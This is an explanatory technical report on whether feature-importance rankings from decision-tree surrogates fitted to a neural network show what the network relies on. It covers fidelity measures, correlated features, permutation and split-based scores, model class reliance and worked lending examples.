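# Surrogate-model importance rankings as evidence of what a neural network relies on

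## What a surrogate is and what it means for a network to rely on a feature

A surrogate-model importance ranking uses one machine-learning model to explain another. An analyst trains a simpler model, the surrogate, to copy the outputs of a model that is too complicated to read, then ranks the inputs by how much each one matters in the surrogate. In this report, the complicated model is a neural network and the surrogate is a collection of decision trees. Readers then take the ranking as a description of the network, for example that income matters most, then debt, then the length of the loan. Whether this is justified depends on what the trees learned from the network and on what "matters" means.

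A bank might use a neural network to estimate the risk that a loan applicant will not repay. The network's *features* are the facts it takes in about the applicant, such as income, existing debts and length of the loan. The network is a long formula that multiplies the features by adjustable weights, adds up the results, applies simple nonlinear functions to the sums, and repeats this over several layers. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit past cases. Nobody can read the effect of income off the trained weights, because it depends on a great many of them at once. The network whose behaviour needs explaining is called the *target network*.

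Banks have practical reasons to want an explanation anyway. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper, reports that supervisors generally expect firms to be able to explain the models behind critical decisions. It also cites a 2024 survey of UK financial firms in which the most common explanation tools were feature importance and SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the features. The first known weakness it lists for such tools is inaccuracy, meaning that the explanation may not represent the decision the model made.

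### Trees, forests and boosting

A decision tree predicts a number by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an applicant's income is below 30,000 and, if so, whether debts exceed 40 percent of income. The answers lead each applicant to an end point, called a leaf, and the tree predicts the average value among the training cases that landed there. An algorithm grows the tree by trying the available features and cut points and keeping the split that makes the two resulting groups most uniform in the quantity to be predicted. It repeats this within each group until the groups are small or further splits gain little.

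A single deep tree tends to fit chance patterns in its training data. A *random forest* reduces this problem by averaging many trees, typically hundreds. Each tree is trained on a random resample of the cases, and at each split the algorithm can choose only from a small random subset of the features. This restriction makes the trees less alike. When the subset leaves out income, the tree must split on another feature, which may well be one that rises and falls with income.

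In *boosted trees*, the first tree makes a rough prediction, each later tree learns to predict the remaining errors, and the final prediction is the sum of all the trees' outputs. Forests and boosted trees are both *tree ensembles*.

A *surrogate* is a second model trained to reproduce the target network's outputs. The ICO's *Annexe 3*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, describes surrogates as understandable proxies for an opaque system, often a single decision tree or a list of rules. A random forest of several hundred trees is no easier to read than the network, but it copies curved and interacting effects better than one small tree can, and standard software gives every feature in it an importance score. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a 2024 survey of explanation methods by Xiong, Li and colleagues, lists random forests among the surrogates analysts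 use to find which features matter to a deep network overall.

### From network outputs to a ranking

The whole procedure has four steps.

1. The analyst runs the target network on a set of cases and records its outputs. For the bank, these are the risk estimates. Whether the applicants actually repaid plays no further part.
2. The analyst fits a tree ensemble to the pairs of features and recorded outputs, then checks on fresh cases how closely the copy matches. This closeness is the surrogate's *fidelity*, often given as R², the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the surrogate reproduces.
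3. The analyst computes an importance score for each feature in the ensemble. *Split-based importance* adds up how much all the splits on a feature reduced the error during training. *Permutation importance* is the rise in the ensemble's error when the analyst shuffles one feature's values across cases, so that each applicant gets someone else's income.
4. The analyst sorts the features by score and reports the order as a finding about the network.

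The scores from step 3 describe the surrogate, so using them in step 4 to claim which features matter to the network requires an assumption. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) make this assumption in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, writing that as long as the tree is a good approximation, "it mirrors the computation performed by the blackbox model". *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) likewise allows the analyst to interpret a surrogate in place of the original once the two are similar enough. Hall (2018) is more cautious in *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning*. He says that features that appear high and often in the surrogate tree are *assumed* to be important in the original model, and warns that there are few theoretical guarantees that the tree represents the original model.

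In his own demonstration, Hall simulated an outcome that depended on four features, added eight features of pure noise, trained boosted trees on the data and then fitted a single surrogate tree to their predictions. The four real features stood out in the surrogate, as they should. But noise is easy to leave out, and a surrogate will have more trouble leaving out a feature that the model ignores when that feature closely tracks one the model uses.

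### Three questions that one ranking may be taken to answer

Suppose the bank's network computes its risk estimate from only two features, income and loan length. Each extra standard deviation of income lowers the estimate by 1 point, and each extra standard deviation of loan length raises it by 0.7. The network also receives the applicant's debt-to-income ratio but does not use it. Among applicants, the ratio tends to fall as income rises, with a correlation of −0.8, where 0 would mean no straight-line relation and −1 a perfect one. (This figure is realistic, since *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) puts the strength of this correlation at roughly 0.7 to 0.85 in lending data.) Loan length is unrelated to either income or the debt ratio. Suppose also that the bank's real losses depend equally on the debt ratio and on chance.

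Which feature is the most important? With all the features following bell curves, the sums are short.

| Question | Income | Debt ratio | Loan length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional reliance: points by which the estimate moves when this feature alone moves by one standard deviation | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Unique contribution: variance in the estimate that the other features leave unaccounted for | 0.36 | 0 | 0.49 |
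| Real outcome: share of the variance in losses that the feature accounts for on its own | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0 |

*Functional reliance* means that the network's output changes when this feature changes and all the others stay fixed. By this measure, income ranks highest. The correlation does not affect the result, because the calculation depends only on the formula, not on the applicants.

A feature's *unique contribution* is what it adds to the output beyond what the other features already provide. An applicant's debt ratio predicts much of the variation in income, so among applicants with the same ratio, only 1 − 0.8², or 0.36, of the variance in income remains. No other feature predicts loan length, so it keeps its full 0.7², or 0.49, and moves into first place. If the correlation between income and the ratio were nearly perfect, income's unique contribution would fall almost to zero, even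 though the network would still use income exactly as before.

Which features predict the real outcome depends on the borrowers. Here the debt ratio is the strongest predictor of losses, although the network does not use it, and income predicts losses only because it is correlated with the debt ratio.

So one network has three different "most important features", and none of them is a mistake. Readers get confused when they take a ranking for one question as the answer to another. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) draws a closely related distinction for models trained on real outcomes, between a feature that is informative by itself and one that is still informative once the others are known. It points out that no importance score can give insight into more than one type of association at a time. In its example, a doctor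 with several biomarkers may want to know which ones are associated with a disease, or whether a particular one is worth measuring.

An applicant who wants to know what to change about a refused application is asking about functional reliance. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compared two ways of ranking features for this purpose, using records from the lending site LendingClub. They trained a simple model to predict default and ranked each applicant's features by two versions of the Shapley value, the quantity that SHAP estimates. One version breaks the correlations between features and so credits only features that the model uses. The other preserves the correlations. The researchers then set each applicant's top-ranked features to their average values, one after another. The predicted risk fell much further with the version that breaks the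 correlations, because the other gave some credit to features that the model hardly used.

In a second test in the same paper, Chen and colleagues predicted five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, and left body mass index out of the model. The version that accounts for correlations still gave body mass index some importance, which misrepresents what the model uses. The same behaviour is useful to a biologist looking for candidate genes, and in a simulated search for 40 causal genes among 1,000, this version recovered more of them.

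Evidence that a network does not functionally rely on a feature does not show that its outputs are unrelated to that feature. König, Freiesleben and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposition of Global Feature Importance into Direct and Associative Components (DEDACT)*, describe a model that uses a person's zip code and job experience but not ethnicity. A measure of direct use correctly gives ethnicity a zero, but the model's predictions can still differ between ethnic groups because zip code carries information about ethnicity.

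When people say that a network relies on a feature, they ordinarily mean functional reliance. A surrogate ranking is at best indirect evidence of this, because the ensemble is trained on actual applicants, whose features are correlated. Its training data don't show what happens when one feature changes and the rest stay fixed, unless the analyst adds such cases.

### The two links between the network and the ranking

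A surrogate's ranking is evidence of functional reliance in the network only if two conditions hold. The surrogate must use the same features as the network, to about the same extent, and the importance score must correctly measure how much the surrogate uses each feature.

The first link can fail even when the surrogate copies the network's outputs very well, because two models can give the same outputs on a set of cases without relying on the same features. A model that Ewald and colleagues constructed for a different purpose shows this. It outputs x1 − x2, and in the data x2 is an exact duplicate of x1, so the output is zero on every real case. The model still relies on both features, since changing either one alone changes the output by the same amount. A forest trained on those outputs would make no splits, predict zero everywhere and match the model perfectly on the data, yet it would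 give both features zero importance.

Most failures of this link are less extreme and come from the way tree ensembles treat correlated features. A random forest considers only a random subset of features at each split, so it uses the debt ratio when income is not in the subset. Caraker and colleagues describe how, in boosted trees, whichever of two correlated features the algorithm picks first captures most of the signal they share, and the pick can depend on the random seed. In their example, a credit model is retrained 20 times on the same data, and income can rank first in about half the runs and the debt-to-income ratio in the other half. They found unstable rankings of this kind in 68 percent of 77 public datasets. Their argument is about models in general, so it also applies to surrogates. Two analysts could fit surrogates to the same network with different seeds and publish different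 top features.

Sometimes the surrogate cannot use the network's inputs even in principle. In *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, Hemenway and Wolfe (2026) use forests as surrogates for networks that grade school essays. The networks take the text itself as input, while the forests take 61 measured properties of it, such as sentence length and vocabulary. Hemenway and Wolfe therefore warn against treating the important properties as the network's internal decision process.

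The second link concerns only the surrogate and its score. Split-based importance tends to favour *many-valued features*, which give the trees many places to split, such as an income recorded to the penny rather than a yes-or-no answer. When features are correlated, permutation importance tests the ensemble on *off-data points*, combinations of values that rarely occur, such as a very low income with the debt ratio of a very high one. Reasonable scores also disagree with each other. Ewald and colleagues trained a random forest to predict daily bicycle rentals and ranked its features twice, once by permutation and once by retraining the forest without each feature in turn. Temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of the records were in the top six both times, but in a different order. The software paper *xplainfi* (2026) explains that this should be expected because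 each score measures reliance under one particular way of disturbing the feature, whether by shuffling, drawing plausible replacements or refitting.

The remedy depends on which link has failed, and the ranking alone may not show which. If the trees split on a feature that the network doesn't use, a better importance score will only measure the trees' use of that feature more accurately, so the analyst has to change the surrogate or test the network directly. If the trees copy the network properly but the score misstates how much they use each feature, changing the score may be enough.

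### The running example

A case with a known answer makes it possible to tell them apart. Take a target network with two features, x1 and x2. Both are standard normal, meaning that their values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. The network outputs x1 exactly and ignores x2:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$$

In the bank example, x1 might be income and x2 a figure such as a credit limit that nearly always rises and falls with it. Raising x1 by one unit raises the output by one unit, whatever x2 is, and changing x2 has no effect. A ranking offered as evidence of functional reliance should therefore assign all the importance to x1. Any importance assigned to x2 is an error introduced either in fitting the trees to the network or in summarising the trees with a score.

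## Fitting the surrogate and judging how closely it copies the network

Before fitting the trees, the analyst must choose which numbers they should reproduce, which features they can use, and which inputs to run the network on. Any of these choices can shift importance from a feature the network uses to one it ignores. The usual check, which compares the surrogate with the network on new inputs, will often miss this shift.

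### The outputs to copy

The surrogate should learn the network's outputs, not the real outcomes. In the bank example, a forest trained on the actual losses would rank the debt ratio first, even though the network ignores it.

A forest that has only learned the task can easily be mistaken for one that has copied the network, because two accurate models agree on most cases. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, a study of neural networks trained to copy other networks, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) point out that two classifiers with accuracies of 75 and 95 percent must agree on at least 70 percent of cases, even if neither has learned anything from the other. As a control, they make a second copy, by the same procedure, from an independently trained network. If the second copy matches the first network as well as the first copy does, the agreement comes from the task that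 both networks learned and shows little about either network.

A surrogate can also be trained on either the classifier's decisions or its probabilities. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, notes that probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 become the same label when the analyst records only the decision. In his test this made almost no difference. The mean squared error near the cases to be explained was 0.1094 for surrogates trained on decisions and 0.1093 for those trained on probabilities. But these surrogates were simple logistic formulas, which probably fitted too crudely to benefit from the extra detail in the probabilities. Trees can capture that detail, so it seems safer to keep the probabilities.

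Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, instead copy the network's log-odds, the scale on which a classifier adds up its evidence. This changes which errors count as large. A fall in predicted default risk from 1 percent to 0.1 percent is less than one percentage point but 2.3 units of log-odds, slightly more than a rise from 50 to 90 percent. A feature that separates very safe applicants from safe ones will therefore look more important in a surrogate fitted to log-odds than in one fitted to probabilities. Either scale is valid, but the analyst should say which one the ranking refers to.

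### The features the surrogate receives

Giving the surrogate the same features as the network is the safest choice. If the analyst leaves one out, the surrogate uses the others in its place. In the running example, a surrogate that receives only x2 can do no better than 0.9x2, the best prediction of x1 from x2. All of its importance then goes to x2, which the network ignores. The essay-scoring forests described earlier have this problem by design because they cannot take the text itself as input.

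A surrogate can also include features that the network never receives, such as an applicant's ethnicity. It can show that these features are associated with the network's outputs, but not that the network functionally relies on them.

Giving the surrogate the same feature in a different form than the network received does less harm. Tan and colleagues trained a network on pneumonia patients' records after grouping measurements such as respiration rate into a few ranges. They then fitted their surrogate to the network's outputs using the original measurements. The surrogate's curves still changed at the expected boundaries between ranges. But the surrogate had many more possible split points than the network had ranges, which matters for split-based importance.

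### Where to query the network

The network produces an output for any combination of input values, whether or not such an applicant exists. An analyst can therefore train the surrogate on far more cases than the real data contain, including combinations that the real data lack.

In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* described TREPAN, an algorithm that grows a single decision tree to copy a network's classifications. Ordinary trees choose their lower splits using only the few training cases that reach them. TREPAN uses at least 1,000 cases at every split. When too few training cases reach a split, it constructs the rest and has the network classify them. It draws each constructed feature value separately from that feature's own distribution, subject only to the conditions that lead to the current branch.

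Drawing each feature's values separately removes the correlations between features. One of the datasets had 303 heart patients, with about 270 available for training in each round, so at least 730 of the 1,000 cases used to choose the first split were constructed. If two features had a correlation of 0.9 among the real patients, their correlation in this mixture would be only about 0.24, and a feature the network ignored would no longer substitute well for one it used. Craven and Shavlik report that trees with at most 15 splits agreed with their networks on 86 to 96 percent of test cases in four datasets. All of these test cases were real, so the figures do not measure agreement on constructed cases.

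Later methods often skip the extra queries. Tan and colleagues needed the network only to label an existing set of cases, which they considered an advantage because it takes little computation. The drawback is that all the correlations in the data remain.

Constructed cases can also be a problem, because many of them can fall where real data are sparse. Burger tested this by generating cases around points from a two-feature distribution with a correlation of 0.95, using a cutoff for sparseness that flagged about 10 percent of real points. The cutoff flagged 67 percent of the constructed cases when the noise was independent for each feature and as wide as the data, and 18 percent when the noise preserved the correlation.

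Preserving the correlation did not make impossible values less common. In US census records, about 73 percent of the generated cases broke a physical rule under either method, mostly because they had negative capital gains or losses. Many people have zero for both, and bell-shaped noise added to zero is negative half the time, so with two such features three-quarters of the cases have at least one impossible value. In a separate experiment, shuffling real values within each column broke none of these rules.

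Unusual combinations of feature values are useful for testing functional reliance, because only they can separate two features that normally move together. Impossible values don't help with this, and the analyst can avoid many of them by reusing observed values. Some combinations of observed values may still be impossible, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience.

### Surrogates fitted to masked inputs

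A more radical design replaces the features with on/off switches. *SurrogateSHAP* (Lu, Gadgil and colleagues, 2026) used it to estimate how much each contributor of training pictures (an artist, brand or hospital) matters to an image generator. The switches stand for contributors, not inputs to the generator, but the method is easiest to understand in this setting.

1. Draw a subset of the contributors and write it as a row of ones and zeros, with a one for each contributor included.
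2. Generate images using only the included contributors' prompts, and score the results for quality or variety.
3. Fit boosted trees that predict the score from the row of ones and zeros.
4. Calculate each contributor's Shapley value from the trees. This is the average change in the predicted score when that contributor joins a subset of the others.

On simulated problems with ten contributors and known Shapley values, the error after 512 queries was 0.010 with the trees and 0.085 with KernelSHAP, a standard estimator that doesn't use trees. Lu and colleagues also tried the method on a medical image generator whose images showed a false association between a patient's sex and melanoma. They ranked ten hospitals as sources of the association. When they left out the top-ranked hospital's images, the correlation fell from 0.21 to nearly zero. This result is better evidence than the surrogate's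 fit, because it tests the ranking on the system itself.

The same design can explain a neural network's output for one applicant. A one means the applicant keeps their own value for a feature, and a zero means the analyst substitutes a reference applicant's value. Suppose in the running example that the applicant has x1 = 1.5 and x2 = 1.2, and the reference applicant has zero for both. The network then outputs 1.5 when the applicant keeps their own x1 and 0 when the analyst replaces it, whether or not x2 is also replaced.

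If the analyst sets the switches by independent coin flips, knowing one gives no information about the other. Splitting a tree on the second switch would then leave the same mixture of outputs on both sides and, on average, would not reduce the error. Every switch also has exactly two values, so no feature gets extra places to split. Independent, two-valued switches therefore remove two known sources of bias in tree importance.

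Lu and colleagues instead draw their switches using the Shapley kernel, which favours very small and very large subsets, so contributors tend to be in or out together. With ten contributors, any two switches have a correlation of about 0.29. That is much less than 0.9, but an analyst who wants no correlation can use coin flips.

Masking can still produce inputs unlike any in the training data, such as an applicant's own income combined with somebody else's credit limit. Each surrogate also explains only one applicant relative to one reference. A ranking for the whole network has to average over many applicants and references, and will depend on how the analyst picks the references.

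### Fidelity as R²

For a network f and a surrogate g, fidelity in the sense of R² compares the surrogate's mean squared error with the variance of the network's outputs:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{E[(f(X)-g(X))^2]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(X))}$$

Here X is a case drawn from a stated dataset, and E is the average over that dataset. A perfect copy scores 1, a surrogate that always predicts the network's average output scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. When the output is a decision, analysts often report the percentage of cases where the surrogate and the network agree instead, which can make the surrogate seem a closer copy than it is. If the network approves 95 percent of applicants, a surrogate that approves everybody agrees with it 95 percent of the time.

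In the running example the network outputs x1, which has variance 1, so R² is 1 minus the mean squared error. Take a surrogate that divides its weight equally:

$$g(x_1,x_2) = 0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$$

Suppose a network outputs x1, and x1 and x2 are standardized features with correlation 0.9. The surrogate 0.5x1 + 0.5x2 has an error of 0.5(x1 − x2). The variance of x1 − x2 is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2, so the mean squared error is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 and R² is 0.95. Many analysts would be pleased with that fit, although half of the surrogate's weight is on x2, which the network ignores. The surrogate 0.9x2, which omits x1, has a mean squared error of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 and an R² of 0.81.

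A surrogate that is a weighted sum of x1 and x2 is certain to put x1 first if its R² is above (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation between the two features. This threshold is the R² of the equal split, which is the best fit among weighted sums that give x2 at least as much weight as x1. It is 0.90 for the correlation of 0.8 in the bank example, 0.95 for the running example, and 0.995 for two features with a correlation of 0.99. Trees are not weighted sums, so for them the threshold is a rule of thumb at best. Because the required R² rises with the correlation, no single value can count as good enough for every dataset.

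### When trees pick up a substitute

Tree ensembles may produce neither of these surrogates. The surrogate they produce depends on whether the algorithm can choose from every feature at each split.

If the surrogate can split on x1, it will. Cutting at some output value divides any group of cases into the two subgroups with the most uniform outputs, and because the network outputs x1, this is a cut on x1. At the top of the tree, splitting at zero on x1 removes 64 percent of the variance in the outputs, against 52 percent for x2. A split on x2 can at best tie, which happens mostly in tiny groups, since any feature on which two remaining cases differ will separate them perfectly. Greedy boosting that considers all the features therefore builds its trees almost entirely from x1.

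A random forest cannot always choose between x1 and x2 when it makes a split. Suppose the network receives nine features and the forest considers three at random for each split. Then x2 is available without x1 at a quarter of all splits, and the forest will usually use x2 there if the other features are unrelated to the output. Splits on x1 lower in the tree correct most of the resulting error. The forest can therefore match the network closely even though many of its largest and earliest splits are on x2.

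Letting the forest consider every feature at every split prevents this substitution. It also makes the trees more similar, so averaging them does less to cancel chance patterns in the data. This matters less for a surrogate, because the network always gives the same output for the same input, leaving no noise in the target to fit. Common software also allows random feature sampling in boosted trees, and turning it on brings the substitution back.

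Greedy selection can still lead boosting to use a feature that the network ignores. Suppose the network subtracts debts from income and ignores a third input, disposable income. If income and debts are independent and equally variable, each has a correlation with the output of magnitude 0.71, while disposable income might have a correlation of 0.9. A tree splits on one feature at a time, so boosting would start with disposable income, because one split on it captures as much of the output as many splits on income and debts. The running example is an easy case for boosting because one feature matches the output exactly.

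### What fidelity on real data does not cover

Importance scores based on shuffling run the surrogate on cases that are not in the data, so its fidelity on real cases is only half of what matters. To see this, take the *prediction-change score*, which measures how far a model's own output moves, without comparing it with any target. For a model f and one feature, let X be a real case and X′ the same case with that feature's value taken from another applicant. The score is the mean squared change in the output:

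$$D_f = E[(f(X)-f(X'))^2]$$

The square root of a mean square behaves like a distance. To get from f(X) to f(X′), one can go first to g(X), then to g(X′), and then to f(X′). By the triangle inequality, the direct route is no longer than this detour, so the square root of the network's score is at most the square root of the surrogate's score plus the two steps between the models. Exchanging f and g gives the same limit in the other direction. Together:

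$$\left|\sqrt{D_f}-\sqrt{D_g}\right| \le \sqrt{E[(f(X)-g(X))^2]} + \sqrt{E[(f(X')-g(X'))^2]}$$

The first term on the right is the surrogate's root-mean-square error on the original data, which the usual fidelity check measures. The second is its error on the shuffled data. If the analyst has measured only the first, the bound puts no limit on how wrong the importance score may be.

In the running example, the second term is the larger one. Shuffling x2 removes its correlation with x1 and raises the equal-split surrogate's error from 0.22 to 0.71. Its R² falls from 0.95 on the real data to 0.50 on the shuffled data. The R² of the surrogate 0.9x2 falls from 0.81 to −0.81, so on shuffled cases it predicts the network's output much worse than a constant would. A surrogate's score for x2 therefore comes from cases in which the surrogate responds to x2 but the network does not.

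An analyst who can still run the network can easily measure both terms. If both are small, the bound gives a useful guarantee. In particular, two features must rank in the same order in the network as in the surrogate if the square roots of their surrogate scores differ by more than the sum of their bounds. After running the network on the shuffled cases, the analyst could also compute its importance scores directly. The bound does not cover split-based importance, which depends on how the trees were built as well as on what they output.

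### Experiments with fidelity

A low R² at least shows that the surrogate copies the network poorly. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey, cautions that a simple surrogate can misrepresent a strongly nonlinear model. In *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025), a network learned a wavy curve with an R² of 0.98 against the true values, but the best straight-line surrogate of that network had a fidelity of −0.01. A surrogate that poor is easy to reject as an explanation, but it is harder to judge one whose fidelity looks good.

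Eshbaugh's next test used medical insurance costs. The linear surrogate had a fidelity of 0.92 to the network. Against the actual costs, the network had an R² of 0.87, an ordinary linear model trained directly on the costs had an R² of 0.78, and the surrogate had an R² of 0.67. So the surrogate copied the network closely but predicted costs less accurately than the ordinary linear model.

The size of this gap is odd. If all three models had been fitted and scored on the same large sample, these figures would imply that a linear correction could remove most of the network's remaining error and raise its R² to about 0.98. Some of the gap may therefore come from how the models were fitted or how the data were divided. Even so, a surrogate that copies the network well can be poor evidence about what drives insurance costs.

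The third test bears more directly on reliance. Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices using only the middle 80 percent of areas by income, then fitted a linear surrogate and measured its fidelity in three income groups. Fidelity was about 0.65 in the middle group and in the richest tenth, but 0.289 in the poorest tenth. A surrogate that describes the network tolerably well for most homes could be badly wrong for those in poor areas, and if all the homes had been pooled, the majority would have dominated the result.

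Burger found the same problem at a smaller scale. He trained a network to separate two interlocking crescents of points, chose 50 points near its decision boundary, and fitted a surrogate around each one. The mean squared error was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.1094 close to the point the surrogate was meant to explain. Only 4.3 percent of the test cases fell that close, so they hardly affected the average. A measure very similar to R², which compares each surrogate with a constant prediction, was 0.74 overall and 0.26 near the point.

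These surrogates were linear or logistic. Tree ensembles would have followed the curves better, but their errors also vary across the input space, and they too have the least data to learn from where cases are few. For a credit model, it would make sense to report fidelity separately for applicants near the approval cutoff and for any group to which the explanation will be applied.

Burger also tested whether surrogates with equal fidelity give the same explanation. The model was a random forest trained on six features from census records, and the surrogates were local linear models fitted around each of 250 people. He fitted each surrogate several times, changing only how he assembled the nearby training cases. The top feature changed for 8 percent of people when he drew a new sample of real records, and for 16 to 20 percent when he shuffled some or all of the columns first. Yet the mean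 squared error on real neighbouring cases stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066, so comparing the surrogates by fidelity would have given no reason to prefer one top feature to another.

Saves, Palar and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems*, compared many more kinds of surrogate. They wanted to explain a simulation of residential segregation in which residents move house if too many of their neighbours differ from them. The simulation has five inputs, including population density and the residents' intolerance. They ran it five times on each of 50 combinations of inputs, fitted 16 surrogates to the results, and tested them on 150 other combinations. The surrogates included a random forest, boosted trees, neural networks and simple formulas. They ranked the inputs for each surrogate with SHAP and compared the rankings.

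The rankings fell into two clusters, and the authors concluded that in most cases their explanations "characterize the surrogate rather than the underlying Schelling model", a simulation named after the economist who devised it. Correlated inputs can't have been the main cause, because the design spread the inputs evenly and roughly independently over their ranges.

This result may not hold for surrogates in general, because fifty combinations is very few and some of the models fitted poorly. Typical errors ranged from 4.3 for the best model to 11.8 for the worst. Saves and colleagues also found that surrogates with similar predictions tended to have similar explanations. The correlation between the two kinds of similarity was positive for every pair of measures they tried, ranging from 0.27 to 0.92, so a better fit would probably have removed some of the disagreement.

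Saves and colleagues also could not tell which cluster was right, because SHAP needs thousands of runs and one run of the simulation took between three seconds and half an hour. A neural network usually produces an output in a fraction of a second, so an analyst explaining one can train the surrogate on many more cases than they did and can check the result on the network itself.

### The range of importance across equally good surrogates

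Since several surrogates can copy the network about equally well, the analyst could report a feature's importance across all of them. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) developed this idea under the name *model class reliance* in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*.

Calculating model class reliance requires a class of models, such as all linear models, and a reference model that performs well. The *Rashomon set* contains every model in the class whose average error is at most a chosen amount above the reference model's. Each model's reliance on a feature is its error after the feature is scrambled, divided by its error before. A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and 2 means that scrambling doubles the error. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest ratio in the set to the highest. If a surrogate copies the network almost perfectly, its error before scrambling is close to zero,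 which makes the ratio unstable, so the difference between the two errors is a better measure.

The range is easy to work out in the running example if the class consists of weighted sums of x1 and x2, since the weights show directly how much each feature is used. If x2 has weight b and x1 has the best possible weight given b, the surrogate's mean squared error is b²(1 − 0.9²), or 0.19b². The same formula holds for x1, where b is the distance of its weight from 1. This gives the following ranges.

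| Surrogates with R² of at least | Weight on x1 | Weight on x2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 0 to 2 | −1 to 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.49 to 1.51 | −0.51 to 0.51 |
| 0.99 | 0.77 to 1.23 | −0.23 to 0.23 |

At 0.81, the data do not show whether the network uses either feature. At 0.95, every surrogate in the class uses x1 but need not use x2. Reporting this is more honest than reporting the ranking from any one of these surrogates, and it requires only the fidelity and the correlation.

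Fisher and colleagues applied their method to COMPAS, a commercial score used in US courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. They could not examine the model or run it on their own cases, so they fitted a flexible class of models to predict its recorded scores. They concluded that race, sex and unmeasured proxies for these were probably not the main factors in the score.

This surrogate argument rests on a weaker assumption than usual. An ordinary surrogate ranking assumes that the one fitted model relies on each feature as much as the original does. Fisher and colleagues assume only that some well-performing model in their class does, which is enough for their range to include the true value. This assumption still can't be tested when nobody can query the original, and if the class is too narrow, the true value could fall outside the range.

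Finding the extremes is hard for complicated models, and Fisher and colleagues could calculate them only for certain classes, not including tree ensembles. Smith, Mansilla and Goulding later provided an approximate method for forests in *Model Class Reliance for Random Forests*. To find the highest reliance on a feature, the method replaces splits on other features in each tree with splits on that one, wherever this sends the training cases the same way. It then swaps whole trees for others in the forest that make identical predictions but rely on the feature more. Reversing both steps gives the lowest reliance. The altered forest makes the same predictions on the data as the original, so its fidelity there is also the same.

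This requirement is strict for features that are correlated but not identical. In the running example, cuts at zero on x1 and x2 put about one case in seven on different sides, so the method couldn't swap one for the other near the top of a tree. The range it finds may therefore be much narrower than the range across all forests with a slightly lower R².

Refitting the surrogate with different random seeds is easier still, and many analysts will do that instead, but it shows only the models that one algorithm tends to produce. In the running example, greedy boosting would choose x1 every time, so the refits wouldn't reveal that an equal split between x1 and x2 reaches an R² of 0.95. To explore more of the range, the analyst has to make the surrogate use the alternatives, for example by fitting it once without x1 and once without x2 and comparing the fidelity. The surrogate can still reach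 an R² of 1 without x2, but at most 0.81 without x1.

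## Scores from tree splits and their pull towards many-valued features

Tree software usually reports importance scores as soon as it has grown the trees, and many analysts rank the features by these without looking for another score. Zhou and Hooker (2020), in *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods*, note that split-based importance is the default for almost every tree model in scikit-learn, a popular Python library. Calculating the scores takes almost no extra computation, because the software just adds up numbers it has already calculated to choose the splits. But this means that the same cases are used both to choose a split and to measure how good it is, which favours features with many distinct values.

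### The formula and a small tree

For an ensemble of B trees fitted to n cases, the split-based importance of feature j is

$$I_j = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\ \sum_{t\ \text{splits on}\ j}\frac{N_t}{n}\left(V_t-\frac{N_L}{N_t}V_L-\frac{N_R}{N_t}V_R\right)$$

The inner sum covers every split t in tree b that uses feature j. N_t is the number of cases that reach the split, and V_t is the variance of the network's outputs among them. L and R mark the same quantities for the two groups that the split creates. The bracket is the drop in variance, called the *gain*, and N_t/n gives more weight to splits that affect more cases. In boosted trees, V is the variance of the errors left by earlier trees. When the network predicts classes, software often replaces the variance with the Gini index, a measure of how mixed a group is, so the score is also called Gini importance.

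Suppose the bank's network gives eight applicants these risk estimates, in percent:

| | Short loan | Long loan |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 10, 10 | 14, 14 |
| High income | 2, 2 | 6, 6 |

The variance of the eight estimates is 20. A split on income leaves a variance of 4 in each group, so it reduces the variance by 16. A split on loan length would reduce it by only 4, so the tree splits on income first. It then splits each income group on loan length, which removes the remaining variance of 4. Each of these two later splits affects half the applicants, so each adds 2 to loan length's score. Income scores 16 and loan length scores 4, or 80 and 20 percent after the usual scaling.

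These percentages are also values of R². Agarwal, Kenney and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability*, prove that a feature's score in one tree, divided by the variance of the outputs, equals the R² of predictions that use only the splits on that feature. These R² values add up to the R² of the whole tree. Split-based importance therefore divides the surrogate's fidelity on the training cases among the features. This fidelity is usually higher than the fidelity on new cases.

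*Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression* (Scornet, 2020) shows that if the features are independent and their effects add up, each score approaches the variance of that feature's own contribution, which makes the scores easy to interpret. With independent features, the scores for the bank's network would be 1 for income and 0.49 for loan length, which ranks the two in the same order as their functional reliance. Scornet calls importance "intrinsically ill-defined" when features are correlated or interact.

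### How a useless feature earns a score

A cut on a feature unrelated to the output divides the cases at random. The two groups' average outputs will still differ slightly by chance, so the gain on the training cases is nearly always positive and never negative. The algorithm tries every cut the feature allows and keeps the one with the largest gain. A yes-or-no feature allows one cut, while income recorded to the penny allows a cut between any two applicants with neighbouring incomes.

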